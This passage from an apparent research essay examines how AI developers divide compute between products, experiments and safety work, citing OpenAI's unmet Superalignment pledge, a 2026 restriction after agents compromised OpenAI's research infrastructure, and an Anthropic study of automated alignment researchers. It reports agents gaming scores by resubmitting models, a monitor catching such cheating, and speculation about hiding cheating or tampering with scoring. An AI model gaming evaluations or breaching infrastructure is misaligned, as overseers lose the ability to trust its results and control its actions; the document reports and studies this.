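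The hardest part would be showing that nobody had a large store of undeclared chips. Export records could be a starting point for American chips. Rehman notes that the March version of the Chip Security Act allows but does not require the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a chance to test methods that a later agreement would need. Sales are much easier to record when they happen than to reconstruct afterwards, particularly once chips have passed through several resellers.

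## How developers divide scarce compute

Export records can show who holds AI chips, but not how the holders use them. A developer has to divide the same chips among serving customers, running experiments, training the final versions of models, and safety work. As of 2024, OpenAI's managers reviewed this split every quarter, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024).

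### Where the compute budget goes

Final training runs take only a small part of the compute budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024. About $500 million of that went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists OpenAI's reported cloud computing bill for 2024 as $6.8 billion, which leaves about $1.8 billion for serving customers.

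| Use of compute at OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments and other R&D | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving customers (the remainder) | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The last row is rough because it combines two estimates. It also leaves out the chips, not paid for by OpenAI, on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for its own customers. If these added a quarter to OpenAI's compute, which is the upper end of Epoch AI's range, customers' share would be about 41 per cent. That is still well below the 60 to 80 per cent that *AI in 2030* gives for inference. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since the table counts inference as research when models use it to generate training data or attempt RL tasks.

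MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final runs from the models they had released:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. At 25 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 1e25 FLOP on Nvidia's H800 would cost about $22 million. By this method, final training runs took 12.3 per cent of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the company's video models, the figure falls to 12.2 per cent.

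These figures are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the calculations performed is smaller than their share of spending. Even so, a safety team that wants more chips competes mainly with other researchers' experiments and with customers, because final runs use too few chips for cuts there to free many.

No developer appears to have published an audited figure for the share of its compute that goes to safety. Epoch AI divides company spending into R&D compute, other compute, staff and other costs, with no category for safety. A published share would also depend on what the developer counted. For example, a developer might give 2 per cent of its compute to alignment research and monitor 30 per cent of its other work, with monitoring adding 20 per cent to the compute that the monitored work uses. Its safety share would be 2 per cent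 if it counted only the research and about 7.5 per cent if it included the monitoring.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years.

OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, in May 2024. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 per cent. Managers also routinely refused its requests for "flex" compute, extra capacity that researchers could ask for between quarterly budgets. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of Kahn's sources said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive,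 but one said the problem had existed from the start. In 2026 Tech Brew cited a New Yorker report that the team got only around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but the sources' accounts agree with Leike's public statement, so the evidence that the team did not get 20 per cent of the compute is fairly strong. It is less clear whether OpenAI kept the pledge as worded. OpenAI had written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could count other teams' work towards the 20 per cent, but it does not seem to have published figures showing that this work made up the difference.

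The wording also allowed the pledge to become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew. OpenAI used 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If it had secured about 0.2 GW by July 2023, a fifth of that would be 40 MW, or 7 per cent of its capacity at the end of 2024 and 2 per cent a year later. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20 per cent or 5 per cent in each of the four years. At 5 per cent, its share at the end of 2025 would have been about 0.5 per cent. All these shares would be higher if "secured" included chips on order.

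A developer could avoid this problem by pledging a share of its current compute, listing what counts towards that share and letting an outsider check the records.

### Published research as a substitute measure

Outsiders who lack compute figures can count publications instead. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then used a language model to classify each one as safety work or not based on its title. The share of publications about safety had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly fallen at Anthropic.

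The fall at Anthropic may not be real. A reader pointed out that Finke had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which carries much of its safety work. Another objected that developers rarely publish research that improves their best models, so the total omits much of the non-safety work. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers its share. Finke acknowledged that the method counts every publication equally. This makes it a particularly poor guide to compute, because Gemma Scope 2, which took about 5e22 FLOP, counts the same as a paper that needed a few hours on one chip.

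### What happened when OpenAI restricted its own models

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its most capable models and published some data on where the compute went. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the container service it used for training, then soon restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the paused work included training for Astra and its future versions.

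OpenAI then moved its research into more secure environments, one workload at a time, and gave safety and alignment work priority. For a few weeks, space in these environments was scarcer than chips. OpenAI said in its 18 August post that its largest planned RL run was still on hold and many Astra workloads had not yet moved. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the compute for RL experiments on Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

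On 7 August, OpenAI imposed the second restriction, confining Astra to higher-security environments because of its possible cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. OpenAI said this increase offset about 85 per cent of the fall. It did not publish the number of chips, but the percentages imply that other models had about 2.9 times as many as Astra-class models before the restriction (0.85 × 59.2 / 17.2). The table shows the shift for every 100 chips in use before the restriction.

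| | Before | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −59.2% |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +17.2% |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3% |

The fall in total use can be written as

a × f × (1 − r)

where a is the restricted model's share of compute, f is the share of its work that stops, and r is the share of the freed compute that goes to something else. With an r of 85 per cent, even a severe restriction barely reduces total use. It slows work on one model and speeds up work on the others. For the developer, this makes the restriction less costly than the 59.2 per cent suggests. If the 12.8 chips that moved did work worth half as much as before, the developer lost the equivalent of 8.7 chips in every 100, compared with 15.1 if they had stood idle.

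The same figures are discouraging for anyone who hopes to slow AI development as a whole. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that OpenAI's compute moved to other models even though the company wanted its restriction to work. A law that covered only the most capable models might have the same effect unless it also specified how developers could use the freed chips. They could use them for safety research, but OpenAI has not published how much of the extra work on other models was safety research.

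By contrast, the July restriction closed the container service, which supported many kinds of training. This left researchers with fewer alternatives, and RL training compute fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work. Compute seems easier to move when a control applies to one model than when it applies to infrastructure that many models share.

One week at one company is weak evidence for a general rule. The data cover only part of OpenAI's RL work and leave out pre-training and serving customers. They start from a period that the July restrictions had already disrupted, and researchers may have had a backlog of experiments on other models ready to run, which would run out during a longer restriction. The figures also measure chips allocated, not progress. OpenAI chose what to publish, and no similar company without the restriction was available for comparison.

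### Whether safety research lacks compute or people

More compute helps safety research only if the research is short of compute. Leike's complaint suggests that this was true at OpenAI in 2024, and Kahn reports that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues more generally that alignment researchers need ways to turn more compute into better honesty, monitoring and instruction-following, rather than one clever idea. This would take many rounds of experiments, and AI could help with the work but not solve the problem outright.

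By contrast, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are the bottleneck, because there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, is a co-author. The two positions are compatible, since a team that is refused chips lacks compute, while a well-supplied team can run out of people first.

The distinction is also becoming less clear because AI agents now do some of the researchers' work. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day. The median researcher used over $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $140,000 over 230 working days. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says compute also limits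 research progress and may matter more as other limits ease.

### Turning compute into safety research

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* asked whether models could speed up alignment research as much as they speed up the building of their successors. Another Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published in August, gives a partial answer. In it, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

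For each kind, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their results and code, so they could build on each other's work.

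The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

For example, if a model improved from 0.6 to 0.8, the method closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the score on even one benchmark doesn't improve.

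| Misbehaviour | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% |
| Compliance with jailbreaks | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% |
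| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 221 | 26% |

For all ten, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods did better in almost every test with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, human ideas closed an average of 20 per cent of the gap, while the agents' best methods averaged 85 per cent across several runs.

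The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score is also the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements. If the noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would typically score about 8 points too high by luck alone. That is far too little to explain the gap on deception, but enough to matter where the gap was small. In a separate comparison, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

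The methods may have made the models less useful. Anthropic's summary says the fixes did not degrade capabilities, but in the appendix to the study by Chen and colleagues, scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers' check would usually miss a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

Each agent used about $4 of inference an hour at API prices, whereas the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost $960, while the same 240 hours of human work would cost $36,000. Training 160 models for half an hour each takes 80 chip-hours, or $400 at an assumed $5 per chip-hour. These sums leave out the compute for scoring, monitoring and the literature survey, as well as the work of the people who chose the benchmarks and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for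 each.

In a further test, closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. However, the two results are less comparable than they look, because Sonnet was trying to improve the same Petri scores that the researchers used for the comparison, and it had to deal with only ten kinds of misbehaviour, while Anthropic's production training has a broader purpose.

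Automated researchers also need supervision, which takes more compute. The monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. A more determined agent might hide its cheating or tamper with the scoring.

Compute can therefore replace much of a researcher's time on problems that already have good benchmarks. For rare or newly discovered failures, people first have to decide what to measure. Harder problems would also use far more compute per attempt. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when an agent works for days. If each attempt needed eight chips for two days, 150 attempts would take 57,600 chip-hours instead of 75. Five agents working in parallel would need two months to finish them.

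### Whether scarcity helps safety

A chip shortage could give researchers more time to prepare by slowing capability growth, but it could also make each safety control more expensive. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A developer that has to turn customers away gives up revenue for every chip it uses to run a monitor or a safety experiment.

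A simple model can compare the two effects. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose it grows G-fold a year, a dangerous capability arrives when it reaches X times today's level, and safety research gets a constant share s. The danger then arrives after ln(X)/ln(G) years. The total effective compute spent on safety research by that time, in years of today's compute, is

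s(X − 1) / ln(G)

Slower growth allows more time and, unless s falls, more safety work. The table compares compute growth of 2.5-fold and 1.5-fold a year, with X set to 10. The last column shows how far s could fall before slower growth led to less total safety work.

| Gains from algorithms | Time until danger, fast growth | Time until danger, slow growth | Largest harmless fall in s |
|---|---|---|---|
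| None | 2.5 years | 5.7 years | 56% |
| Threefold a year | 1.1 years | 1.5 years | 25% |

If capabilities depend on compute alone, scarcity helps even when developers halve safety's share of compute. If better algorithms also drive progress, cutting that share by more than a quarter cancels the benefit. A chip shortage would probably reduce the assumed threefold gain, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so the true result probably lies between the two rows.

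Evidence on how developers change s under pressure is mixed. OpenAI refused its safety team's requests for compute in 2023 and 2024, and outside evaluators reported in 2026 that their access was shrinking. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* reports that when OpenAI fell behind its competitors, it began winding down side projects such as its Sora video app and moved resources to Codex. Those were product decisions, but they suggest that work unlikely to bring in revenue is vulnerable when resources are short. OpenAI did later give safety work priority and accept a monitoring overhead of 20 per cent, but only after a serious incident, the Hugging Face attack.

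Scarcity will not slow all developers equally. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep increasing their share of the world's compute, as Epoch AI thinks they may, a worldwide shortage would slow smaller companies first and work on the most capable models last. A developer that is short of chips while its rivals are not gains no extra time for safety and has the strongest reason to cut controls. When compute grows more slowly, a developer takes longer to make up for the compute a control uses, but a rival that skips a control with a 20 per cent overhead still has only 1.2 times as much compute for useful work, however slowly both companies grow.

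Scarcity is therefore more likely to help if developers cannot save chips by dropping controls. OpenAI's Pachocki wants governments to make companies' safety commitments mandatory and have outside auditors or public agencies enforce them, according to The Next Web. These rules would protect required controls such as monitoring and testing before release. They would do less for alignment research whose results nobody can specify in advance, unless they also reserved a share of compute for it.
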